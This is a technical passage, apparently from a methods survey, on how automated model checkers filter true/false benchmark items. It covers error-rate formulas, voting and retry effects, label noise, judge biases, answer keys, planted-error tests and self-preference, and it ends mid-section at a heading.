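Let e be the share of faulty items before the check, f the false confirmation rate, and t the share of sound items that the checker approves. In the earlier formula for the pass rate, f was b and t was 1 − a. Of all the items, a share ef is faulty and passes, and a share (1 − e)t is sound and passes. The remaining error rate is the faulty part of everything that passes:

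remaining error rate = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t)

Suppose a builder has 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty, and the checker approves 96% of the 900 sound ones, or 864. If the false confirmation rate is 75%, 75 faulty items also pass, and the remaining error rate is 75/939, or about 8.0%, which is only a fifth lower than the original 10%. If the false confirmation rate is 20%, 20 faulty items pass, and the remaining error rate is 20/884, or about 2.3%.

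The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of faulty items to sound ones:

odds after the check = odds before the check × f/t

Before the check, 100 items are faulty and 900 are sound, so the odds that an item is faulty are 1 to 9. The check lowers the error rate only if it approves a smaller share of the faulty items (f) than of the sound ones (t). If it approves 96% of both, it removes 40 items and the error rate stays at 10%.

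Other papers use the same formula for related problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many solutions and submit one that a verifier accepts. Its "precision ceiling", the highest accuracy such a system can reach on a task, is 1 minus the remaining error rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for a verifier that accepts every correct solution (t = 1) and shows that the share of errors among accepted solutions rises as the generator gets weaker.

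The quality of the generator therefore matters as much as the quality of the check. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), a model wrote false sentences by replacing one phrase in a simple fact, such as a birthplace. A manual check of a sample found that 99% were false, as intended, so the starting error rate was about 1%. It can also be much higher. Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with the label of 30% of the captions that Mistral 7B had written as definitely true, and with 16% of GPT-4's. With t = 96%, the same check leaves very different benchmarks:

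| Faulty before the check | Remaining if f = 75% | Remaining if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 25.1% | 8.2% |

A weak check of simple facts leaves a cleaner benchmark than a good check of a careless generator's work.

The false confirmation rate is an average over different kinds of fault, which limits how much a better checker can help. Suppose 40 of the 100 faulty items come from wrong keys and the other 60 conflict with the reference. A checker that follows the reference approves all 40. If it also approves 20% of the other 60, 52 faulty items pass and the remaining error rate is 5.7%. Even if it caught all 60, the rate would be 40/904, or 4.4%, and the builder would have to check the keys to lower it further.

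### More checkers and more attempts

Requiring a second checker to approve each item can catch more errors. If the two checkers' errors are independent and f = 75%, both approve 0.75² = 56% of faulty items and 0.96² = 92% of sound ones, which lowers the remaining error rate from 8.0% to 6.4%. If the second checker always gives the same verdict as the first, the rate stays at 8.0%.

Real checkers are somewhere in between. If the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, they both approve a share f² + ρf(1 − f) of the faulty items and a share t² + ρt(1 − t) of the sound items.

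| Rule | Remaining if f = 75% | Remaining if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Two must approve, independent errors | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| Two must approve, ρ = 0.5 | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Two must approve, identical verdicts | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Two of three must approve, independent errors | 8.6% | 1.1% |

The last row shows that extra checkers can do harm. If each of three checkers approves 75% of faulty items, a majority will approve 84% of them. The majority also approves more sound items, 99.5% instead of 96%, but this doesn't make up for the extra errors. With these numbers, a majority of three is better than a single checker only if f is below 54%. Liu and colleagues required two of three models to approve, which works much like a majority vote, so their rule helps only if the individual reviewers are reasonably good at finding faults.

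Iyengar proves that, in general, a majority vote lowers the precision ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. He tested this with eight model judges that graded solutions without an answer key. On the competition problems of MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra calls made almost no difference to the final results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they helped, reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar's condition also applies to a checker with an answer key, but these rates don't, because that checker has an easier task.

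Retrying rejected items can also let errors through. Suppose an item stays faulty however often the generator rewrites it, because the key is wrong or the question has several right answers. If the checker accepts a faulty item 20% of the time (f = 20%) and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it rejects the item three times is 0.8³ = 51.2%, so 48.8% of such items get through. If all 100 faulty items in the example are of this kind and every rejected item gets up to two more attempts, about 49 faulty items pass along with nearly all 900 sound ones. The remaining error rate is 5.1% instead of 2.3%.

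Retries don't have this effect if every attempt has the same 10% chance of being faulty. An accepted item is then as likely to be faulty on the third attempt as on the first, and the rate stays at 2.3%. The harm comes from differences between questions. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with easy and hard tasks. The generator succeeds less often on the hard tasks, so they need more attempts, and the answers the verifier accepts are more likely to be wrong.

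Liu and colleagues kept a question only if all twelve of its variants passed. If verdicts on the variants were independent, a question with a permanent fault would survive with a probability of only about 0.0002 (0.488¹²). But independence is unlikely when the answer key is wrong, because a reviewer that doesn't know the right answer will probably miss the error in every variant.

### What wrong labels do to scores

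Suppose 5% of the labels in a true/false benchmark are flipped at random, and a model judges 98% of the statements correctly. It gets credit for correct judgements on the 95% of items with right labels, and for mistakes on the 5% with wrong labels:

measured accuracy = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%

If 5% of the labels are flipped, a model that answers 98% of items correctly appears to have an error rate of 6.8% instead of 2%. Nearly three quarters of these apparent errors are correct answers to items with wrong labels. A perfect model would score 95%. If all the faulty items in the earlier example have flipped labels, the 98% model would score 95.8% when 2.3% of items remain faulty and 90.3% when 8.0% do.

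Random label flips lower the scores of strong models the most. A model that guesses scores 50% with or without them. When 5% of labels are flipped, the gap between any two models' scores shrinks by a tenth. The ranking stays the same on average, but small differences become harder to detect.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured how correcting labels changed scores on a test in which models choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. They scored the same GPT-5.5 answers to 4,861 items against three versions of the labels. Accuracy was 85.4% with the original labels, 91.8% with a 2022 revision, and 95.6% after lexicographers corrected that revision. ConSeC, an older and weaker system, gained only 3.1 points from the first version to the last. Language models selected the items for the lexicographers to review, which may have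 favored models like GPT-5.5 in the final step. But 6.4 of the 10.2 points GPT-5.5 gained came from the 2022 revision, which people made before GPT-5.5 existed.

Wrong labels can also change the ranking if some models have learned them, because those models gain points for wrong answers. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores responses for use in training) agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it to them.

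### Sound items that the checker rejects

With t = 96%, the checker in the example rejects 36 of the 900 sound items. If these are a random selection, removing them only makes the benchmark smaller. But the items a checker gets wrong are likely to be hard, and removing them makes the benchmark easier.

Suppose 720 of the sound items are easy and 180 are hard, and the checker rejects 1% of the easy ones and 16% of the hard ones, which is still 36 in total. A model that gets 98% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones right would score 90.4% on all 900, but 91.4% on the 864 that pass. If the tested model fails on every item that the checker rejects, its score rises to 94.2%. This could happen if the two models were trained on similar text and reproduce the same misconceptions.

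Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this effect in grammar tests, where a model has to pick the more acceptable sentence in each pair. They used pairs in English and Quebec French for which they had individual judgements from 12 to 21 people. Among the pairs whose labels most people supported, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged as doubtful than on those it accepted. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random did not change them. When they repeated the study in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points and the increase was 1.6.

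In one French pair, eleven of twelve native speakers preferred *matériaux* to *médiums* as the word for an artist's materials. All seven automatic checks flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred *matériaux*. A filter that deletes this pair removes the kind of disagreement between models and people that the benchmark was meant to find.

Pairs that a single person flagged were also 13.7 points harder for the models, so part of the gap reflects ordinary difficulty. The researchers also tried a prompt that showed the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, which is closer to confirming a true/false label. With this prompt, the gap in English and French was 14 to 19 points, depending on the checker. These checkers had no answer key, and grammar has no equivalent of "20 = 5t²", so a checker that follows a reference should lose fewer hard items.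 If it relies on its own knowledge instead, it will again reject sound questions that it can't answer.

A rise in scores after filtering is therefore hard to interpret. In *STaD* (2026), filtering removed 551 of 1,324 hard mathematics problems, and a small model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. The paper takes this as a sign that the removed problems were ambiguous or noisy. However, the model had solved 23% of them, about half its rate on the rest, which could also happen if many were sound but difficult.

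Some builders accept the loss. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for model judges, leaves out the hardest 5% of its items, which are the most informative but also the most likely to have wrong labels. Tang and Qu recommend having people review flagged items instead of deleting them. In the example with f = 20%, people would read the 116 rejected items, 80 faulty and 36 sound, to recover the sound ones. The 20 faulty items that the checker approved would remain, because nobody would review the 884 approved items.

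## Experiments in which checkers judge work known to be wrong

The number of errors that remain after a check depends heavily on f, the false confirmation rate. In experiments with work known to be wrong, f has ranged from about 1% to more than 75%. Most of this variation seems to come from the task and from whether the checker has an answer key.

### Checkers without an answer key

In the study by Jain and colleagues, 14 models wrote feedback on faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback. Experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it suggested a wrong fix or described code that wasn't there. When judging, each model saw the assignment, the student's program, the test results, the feedback and a corrected program. The corrected program came from the same model as the feedback, so it could contain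 the same mistake.

Most validators approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In the example with 10% faulty items, about 8% of the items approved by a checker with these rates would still be faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. All 14 validators missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

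A majority vote didn't help. It caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 validators mark it invalid. A veto makes sense when validators rarely flag feedback. At the rates above, they are about six times as likely to flag invalid feedback as valid feedback (25% against 4%), so a flag is much better evidence than an approval. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and even a rule that rejected feedback after a single flag would miss the 26% of invalid feedback that no validator flagged.

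Their other method, a regression correction, estimates how much of a model's feedback is valid without deciding which pieces are. The idea is easiest to see with one validator. If people have measured t and f, the approval rates for sound and faulty items, the pass rate reveals the share of faulty items e:

e = (t − pass rate) / (t − f)

Suppose the validator approves t = 96% of correct items, f = 75% of wrong items and 93.9% of all items. The estimated share of wrong items is then e = 0.021/0.21 = 10%, although the validator rejected only 6.1% of the items. This estimate is fragile when the validator approves many wrong items. Here, an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate changes e by almost five points, while with f = 20% it would change e by only 1.3.

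Jain and colleagues applied this to all 14 writers and 14 validators at once. They found the values of 42 unknowns (each writer's share of valid feedback and each validator's two error rates) that best fit the 196 approval rates. A penalty kept the estimates close to the human labels where these existed. Without labels, the largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the method did as well as the best veto, and with labels for five writers, this error fell to 1.2 points.

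Jain and colleagues call the 1.2 points a maximum error, but calibration uses five of the six labeled writers and leaves only one for testing, so the figure is an average over the six ways to choose that writer. The best veto's error of 2.8 points is the largest of six, which is a harder standard. The regression also assumes that a validator makes errors at the same rate whoever wrote the feedback. Its main limitation for a benchmark builder is that it can show that 10% of the items are faulty but not which ones.

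### Describing success before seeing the work

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found a similar bias in models that judge the work of AI agents. The agents attempted about 1,300 tasks on websites, in desktop programs and with a simulated robot. A model then judged from the screens and the agent's actions whether the agent had succeeded. The correct answers came from scripts with access to the state of the website, computer or robot. The researchers corrected errors in the scripts for the web tasks, and the new versions agreed almost perfectly with human labels.

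Some models detected only 50% of the failures, and they sometimes wrote detailed reasoning to defend a wrong verdict. This agreement bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs, and it was worse when the prompt allowed only two verdicts, success or failure. Majority voting helped little because the models' repeated verdicts were biased in the same direction.

Their remedy has two steps. The model first sees the task and the opening screen, but not the agent's actions, and describes what a successful attempt would involve. If the task is to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart, the description might include comparing prices and checking that the case isn't transparent. The model then judges the agent's actions with this description in the prompt. The method improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. Andrade and colleagues think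 it works because the model forms its expectations before the agent's work can influence them.

A checker of true/false statements already has the reference answer. A builder could ask it to list any other correct answers before showing it the false statement. If the checker had listed Ganymede as a moon of Jupiter, it would be less likely to reject Ganymede later. This use of the two-step method is untested.

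### Checkers that reject too much

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o, nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The datasets supplied the correct labels, which the models did not see. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. In other prompts, Braun asked "Is this clause valid?" or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. The models had to answer in one word.

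In English, all five models confirmed statements less often when asked the yes/no question than when asked the neutral one. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when it saw both, but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times. With the yes/no question, it gave 48% more correct negative answers and 29% more incorrect ones. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that models favor the word "no" whatever it means. He drew it because "no" was also common when he asked whether they disagreed. But answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, so GPT-4o would have said "no" 2,129 times if it had kept its answers from the neutral prompt. It said "no" 1,476 times, and the other four models also said it less often than consistent answers would require. With all the English prompts, models moved away from the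 option named in the question. The neutral prompt listed that option first, so a preference for the first of two options could explain the same results.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger evidence of excessive rejection, but in programs that models had written. For each of 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a software bug, a model wrote a program to decide whether any proposed solution was correct. The model had the instructions and could try things out, but couldn't see the official verifier. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions whose correctness they had established.

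Across 19 models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67% of the valid solutions and rejecting 95% of the invalid ones. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analyzed further, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In the banking example, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. Its program rejected all nine valid solutions, and the model's own tests never confirmed that the program would accept a complete valid solution.

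One explanation fits both kinds of result. A model that reads feedback or an agent's work approves it unless it finds a fault, so it wrongly approves work when it misses one. A program that lists what a valid solution must contain rejects anything its author didn't foresee, including valid solutions. Braun's models didn't show the same bias toward approval, possibly because they were choosing between two categories in one word and had no finished work to approve.

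### What an answer key changes

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much an answer key helps a model judge answers. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. They first corrected 15 of the 40 MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Experts then labeled 1,200 answers by six models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models judged the same answers with different reference answers in the prompt.

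The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts matched the experts' when it judged answers one at a time. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

The expert's answer helped most on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. This supports the argument that a checker with an answer key doesn't need to be as capable as the models the benchmark will test. Some small models with the expert's answer judged better than larger ones without it.

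Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges reference answers that people had edited to contain an error. The judges approved few incorrect answers but rejected many correct ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. In some cases, a judge detected the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly.

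The low rate of false approvals doesn't apply to a benchmark with a wrong answer key. The models that wrote the answers in this experiment hadn't seen the altered reference, so their correct answers conflicted with it. A "true" statement generated from a wrong key matches that key, so there is no conflict for the checker to detect.

A reference answer is also less useful when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that reference answers helped judges on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries. On the summaries, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on sound and faulty items) was 0.552 with one correct summary as the reference and 0.565 with no reference. Guessing would score 0.5.

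Access to the source text affected scores more than the choice of judge did. On a dataset of claims to be checked against source texts, three judges with very different prices scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. A checker with an answer key therefore works best on questions with one definite answer, such as the one about the falling ball.

Lee and colleagues also tested their judges with correct answer keys, and this experiment is the closest to confirming labels. Half the answers were right and half were wrong. When the wrong answers were plausible, GPT-5 graded between 99.4% and 100% of cases correctly on four question sets. Even if all its errors were approvals of wrong answers, its false confirmation rate would be at most 1.2%. Weaker judges did worse. Llama-3.3-70B graded 92.0% of the science cases correctly, which allows a false confirmation rate of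 up to 16%.

All 13 judges already recognized these answers as wrong, so their knowledge may have helped them grade. But GPT-5 still graded at least 98.1% of cases correctly when the researchers replaced the answer keys with plausible wrong ones, so that its knowledge worked against it. It can evidently compare a short answer with a key almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how well it would judge a false statement with a more complex error, such as swapping cause and effect.

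Most graders with an answer key reject too much rather than too little:

- In *Beyond Case Law*, a benchmark of questions about statutes, a model grader accepted 3% of the answers that people considered wrong and rejected 15% of those they considered right. It often rejected answers that were correct but less specific than the official one. These rates follow from the counts in *Beyond Case Law* (2026).
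- In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of facts that models fail to recall, 13 of a grader's 14 disagreements with human labels were correct answers it had rejected. It rejected "1776", for example, because the key gave the full date.
- In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against references produced 66 errors that were too strict and 5 that were too lenient among 624 answers. Most of the strict errors occurred because the list of accepted answers was incomplete.

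*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, classified the errors of two judges. DeepSeek-R1's errors included 21 wrong answers that it had accepted, while the other judge's included 2.

In a benchmark, strict grading is safe only for statements labeled "true". The checker approves a statement labeled "false" when it considers the content wrong, so a grader that rejects correct answers missing from the answer key will also approve true statements mislabeled "false".

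| Checker's error | Effect if the label is "true" | Effect if the label is "false" |
|---|---|---|
| It takes a wrong answer for a right one | false confirmation | false rejection |
| It takes a right answer for a wrong one | false rejection | false confirmation |

If a grader's errors are mostly failures to recognize answers that match the key, a reported match is good evidence that a statement is true, but a reported mismatch is weaker evidence that it is false.

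Retrieved facts help model judges with the mismatches. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* includes 26 answers that people judged factually correct although they were wrong according to the references. Model judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Benchmark builders who can't look up facts for every item could do so only for the false statements.

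### Asking for a verdict instead of a confirmation

A prompt that states the label can also influence the verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added short remarks to the prompts of judges that inspect an agent's work. Asserting a verdict changed the judges' decisions far more than only asking them to check for a problem. The effect grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely", and it was largest when the remark was attributed to an expert. On four of five datasets, a false claim that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim that it had succeeded.

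These judges had no answer key, so a checker that has one would probably be swayed less. Still, the prompt "Statement B is definitely false. Please confirm" has the features that swayed them most. Asking whether a statement is definitely false sets a useful standard of proof, but the prompt shouldn't assert that the statement meets it.

The falling-ball prompt at the start asks questions instead of making assertions, but it still reveals both labels, and "yes" always means approval. A checker with a habit of saying "yes" would approve every item. The following version, also an illustration, avoids both problems. It starts with the same question and correct answer, then continues:

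> Statement: "The ball reaches the ground after 4 seconds." Using the question and the correct answer, choose one verdict: TRUE if they establish the statement, FALSE if they rule it out, or UNDETERMINED if they do neither. Before the verdict, explain which information decides it. If the statement gives a different answer from the correct one, explain whether both could be right.

If the labels are hidden, a checker that always gives the same verdict can approve at most one statement of each pair. It is better to send the two statements separately, because a checker that sees both may guess that exactly one is true.

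The evidence for this wording is indirect. Andrade and colleagues found more bias with two verdicts than with finer scales, and Braun found that yes/no questions and neutral choices gave different results, but neither study used statements with an answer key. Builders can find out which prompt works better on their own data by trying both on items with known errors.

### Planting errors to test the checker

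To run such a test, a builder takes items that people have confirmed as sound, introduces a known fault into some of them, and mixes them with the rest. The share of altered items that the checker approves is an estimate of f, and the share of unaltered items it approves is an estimate of t. Because f differs between kinds of fault, the builder should include undetermined statements, second right answers and wrong keys as well as swapped labels, and count each kind separately.

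*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such tests for model judges. In one experiment, a model edited records of agents' behavior to make them either break the rules or comply with them. Human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 planted violations, but only 2 of the 16 compliant records. Planted errors therefore need checking too, since an edit may fail to make the item wrong.

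Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of the 16 compliant records correctly but only 11 of the 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the compliant records, judging 12 of them correctly and 14 of the violations. These samples are small, so 11 out of 16 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 41% to 89% (at 95% confidence). Even a checker that caught all 16 errors could have a false confirmation rate as high as 17%. Catching 100 out of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%.

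Yin and colleagues made sure that their benchmark would expose a verifier that always accepts or always rejects, and they included reworded versions of valid solutions. For true/false items, the equivalent is a correct statement in different words, such as "The fall lasts two seconds". A checker that rejects it is comparing wording instead of meaning. Yin and colleagues also examined the original benchmarks' verifiers and removed 45 of 267 tasks because of defects, so existing labels may not be good enough for a test.

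The checker's reasons also matter. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether judges can tell if documents are up to date, scores the reason for each objection because a judge can easily object for the wrong reason. If a builder changes the height in the context to 30 m and the checker flags only that the ball's mass is missing, it has missed the planted error, and counting the objection as a success would overstate the checker's ability.

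Planted errors may also be easier to find than the generator's own mistakes. Suppose 10% of the items are faulty, and the checker approves 50% of these natural errors but only 20% of planted ones. If it also approves t = 96% of correct items, the overall pass rate is 91.4%. Using f = 20% from the planted errors, the builder would estimate that 6.1% of the original items were faulty and 1.3% of the approved ones still are, but the true error rate among approved items would be 5.5%. Builders should save real faults found in earlier versions of the benchmark, because they make the test more realistic.

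## Checks by the same model that wrote the statement

The model that wrote a statement may be the least able to find mistakes in it. A self-check could miss them because of gaps in the model's knowledge, a preference for its own text, or the influence of the earlier conversation, and each of these causes has a different remedy.

In the earlier example of a planet with rings, the answer key mentions only Saturn. A model that lacks the fact that Neptune also has rings may write "Neptune has rings" as the false statement. It still lacks that fact when it checks the statement, so it approves the "false" label.

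Bias toward its own text could cause a model to misjudge a statement even when it has the knowledge to check it. The model may rate the statement as more plausible because the wording is what it would have produced.

If the model checks a statement right after writing it, the earlier conversation can affect the result. The instruction to write a false statement is still in the prompt, so the model can confirm the label "false" without examining the statement. It can also repeat any faulty reasoning from the first step. A fresh session that contains only the question, answer, context and statement removes the influence of the earlier conversation.

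### How often models approve their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the self-preference that remains when a model checks answers in a fresh session. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the wrong answers from all six, including its own. The prompt didn't reveal which model had written an answer or what the correct answer was. Having every model check every model's answers separates self-preference from two other effects. A lenient checker approves wrong answers from every model, and a persuasive generator gets its wrong answers past every checker. Self-preference appears only when a model checks its own answers.

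The full grid contains 122,364 judgements. After adjustment for lenient checkers and persuasive generators, the odds that a model approved a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At these ratios, a checker that approves 60% of other models' wrong answers would approve 78% to 93% of its own.

In a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models approved their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant for the six models together, but not for any one of them after correction for multiple tests. The difference matters because favoring their own right and wrong answers equally would only make models more lenient checkers, while favoring the wrong ones more makes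 them worse at telling right from wrong.

Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a checking error were 56.2 times as high for incorrect answers as for correct ones. This figure covers only models judging their own answers, so it measures leniency, not whether models favor their own answers over those of other models. On average, the models approved 71% of their wrong answers and rejected roughly 16% of their right ones. When an item passes a check with these rates, the odds that it is faulty fall by only about 15% (0.71/0.84 ≈ 0.85).

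Hiding the proposed answer worked worse than asking directly. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first attempt, 79% of the new answers repeated the original mistake or were compatible with it, and about 8% were right. Used as a check, this method accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Asking a narrower question worked better. When a model's second answer differed from its first, one call turned the difference into a neutral question about the image. Another call answered that question with neither answer in its prompt, and a third matched the observation to one of the two answers. This lowered the average approval rate for wrong answers to 40% but raised the rejection rate for right answers to about 38%. The odds that an approved item is faulty would fall by about 36%, but many sound items would be rejected.

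These rates are probably much worse than a builder of true/false statements should expect. In a separate comparison, models' approval rate for wrong answers was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones, and none of the checkers had an answer key. A key supplies the kind of information they lacked. In a small test about the position of marked regions, giving the checkers the coordinate that decided the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%, but a true but irrelevant coordinate didn't help.

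*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a text experiment similar to checking true/false labels. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and each model then classified what it had written in a separate query. On average, the models contradicted their intended labels 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. The paper doubles these rates so that 1 corresponds to guessing, which gives scores of 0.22, 0.64 and 0.03.

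In the same study, each model wrote new questions related to exam questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and then altered its answers to include a subtle error. When it later graded the answers, its verdicts differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases (0.62 on the doubled scale). The rate ranged from 18% for Claude 3.5 to 43% for Gemini 2.0.

The 31% combines altered answers that the model graded as correct with original answers that it graded as incorrect, so it isn't a false confirmation rate. Some of those original answers may have been wrong, and some alterations may not have introduced an error. Still, the result shows that a self-check isn't an automatic approval, because models often disagree with what they wrote earlier. Their consistency also depended on the task. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.0 contradicted under 5% of its own examples and Claude 3.5 contradicted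 about 30%, but in the second, Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself more often than Claude 3.5.

Together, the two studies suggest that a model can catch its slips when it rereads a statement in a fresh session, but that it repeats mistakes caused by gaps in its knowledge.

### How much of this is self-preference?

A model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, where answers could be checked for correctness. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, with the models' names hidden and each pair shown in both orders. Knowing which answers are correct controls for quality, and using the same seven models for every judge makes the judges comparable.

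The models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. When only one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to prefer the wrong answers they did give. The 86% figure matters more for a self-check, because only a faulty item can be wrongly confirmed. Models preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

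However, a model may also judge badly on problems it can't solve, whoever wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counting only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with this control. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better answer, compared with 41.1% for other models' wrong answers. Gemma 2 9B, however, still favored its own inferior replies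 to general requests by 23 points. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference once the control is in place, so the improvement that Chen and colleagues saw may reflect better judgement in general.

The stronger effect in medical images may be due to the format. A judge that compares two answers usually has to pick one even when it can't determine which is right, but a checker given a single answer can reject it. The checker may approve its own wrong answer because it would give that answer again, and reject another model's wrong answer because it would give a different one. This would look like self-preference even if the checker didn't favor its own wording.

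The control has the opposite weakness when both models give the same wrong answer. Swapping one model for the other doesn't remove the shared mistake, so none of it shows up as self-preference in the comparison. A cleaner test would have another model reword the checker's own wrong answers. If the checker approved them at the same rate, wording wouldn't be the cause.

A faulty item can pass the check because the checker prefers familiar wording or because it lacks a relevant fact, and these problems need different remedies. Having another model reword the statements might reduce the preference for familiar wording, but it wouldn't supply a missing fact, such as that Neptune has rings.

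### When the generator also takes the test

Shared mistakes cause a further problem if the builder later tests the generator on its own benchmark. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks and then had each model take all of them. To measure self-bias, they divided each model's score on its own benchmark by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio for a benchmark made by people. A model that scores average on the human benchmark and 10% above average on its own therefore has a self-bias of 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

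Wrong labels were the main cause of the bias. When the researchers kept human-written questions but let each model supply the answer key, the bias was 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Writing style and choice of topics had much smaller effects. Wrong labels made up 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, although the effects overlap and add up to more than the total bias.

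Label errors that match a model's own mistakes raise its score, unlike random label errors. Suppose a model misjudges 5% of the statements in a benchmark, and the recorded labels contain exactly the same mistakes. That model scores 100%, while a model that judges every statement correctly scores 95%, so the benchmark ranks the worse model higher.

Statements made from reference questions are less prone to this problem because their labels come from a recorded answer. It can still occur when a statement labeled "false" is actually true. If the generator writes the statement about Neptune's rings and approves it as false, it will probably also answer "false" when tested and be marked correct.

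Combining benchmarks from several generators reduces the advantage of any one of them, but can leave most of the wrong labels in place. With a simple mix, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. When Yuan and colleagues showed each generator the other models' answers and asked it to reconsider its labels, label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

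A model doesn't always have a visible advantage when tested on statements it helped generate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of real and false bibliography entries for testing programs that detect invented citations. GPT-5.1 wrote some of the false entries and was later tested as a checker. It detected at least 74% of the false entries in nine of the eleven main categories. It did worse on swapped authors and slightly altered titles, two categories for which it had written no entries. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5.1 can recognize false entries it wrote, because it also flagged 41% of the real entries and would have caught many false ones just by flagging so often.

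### How often different models make the same mistake

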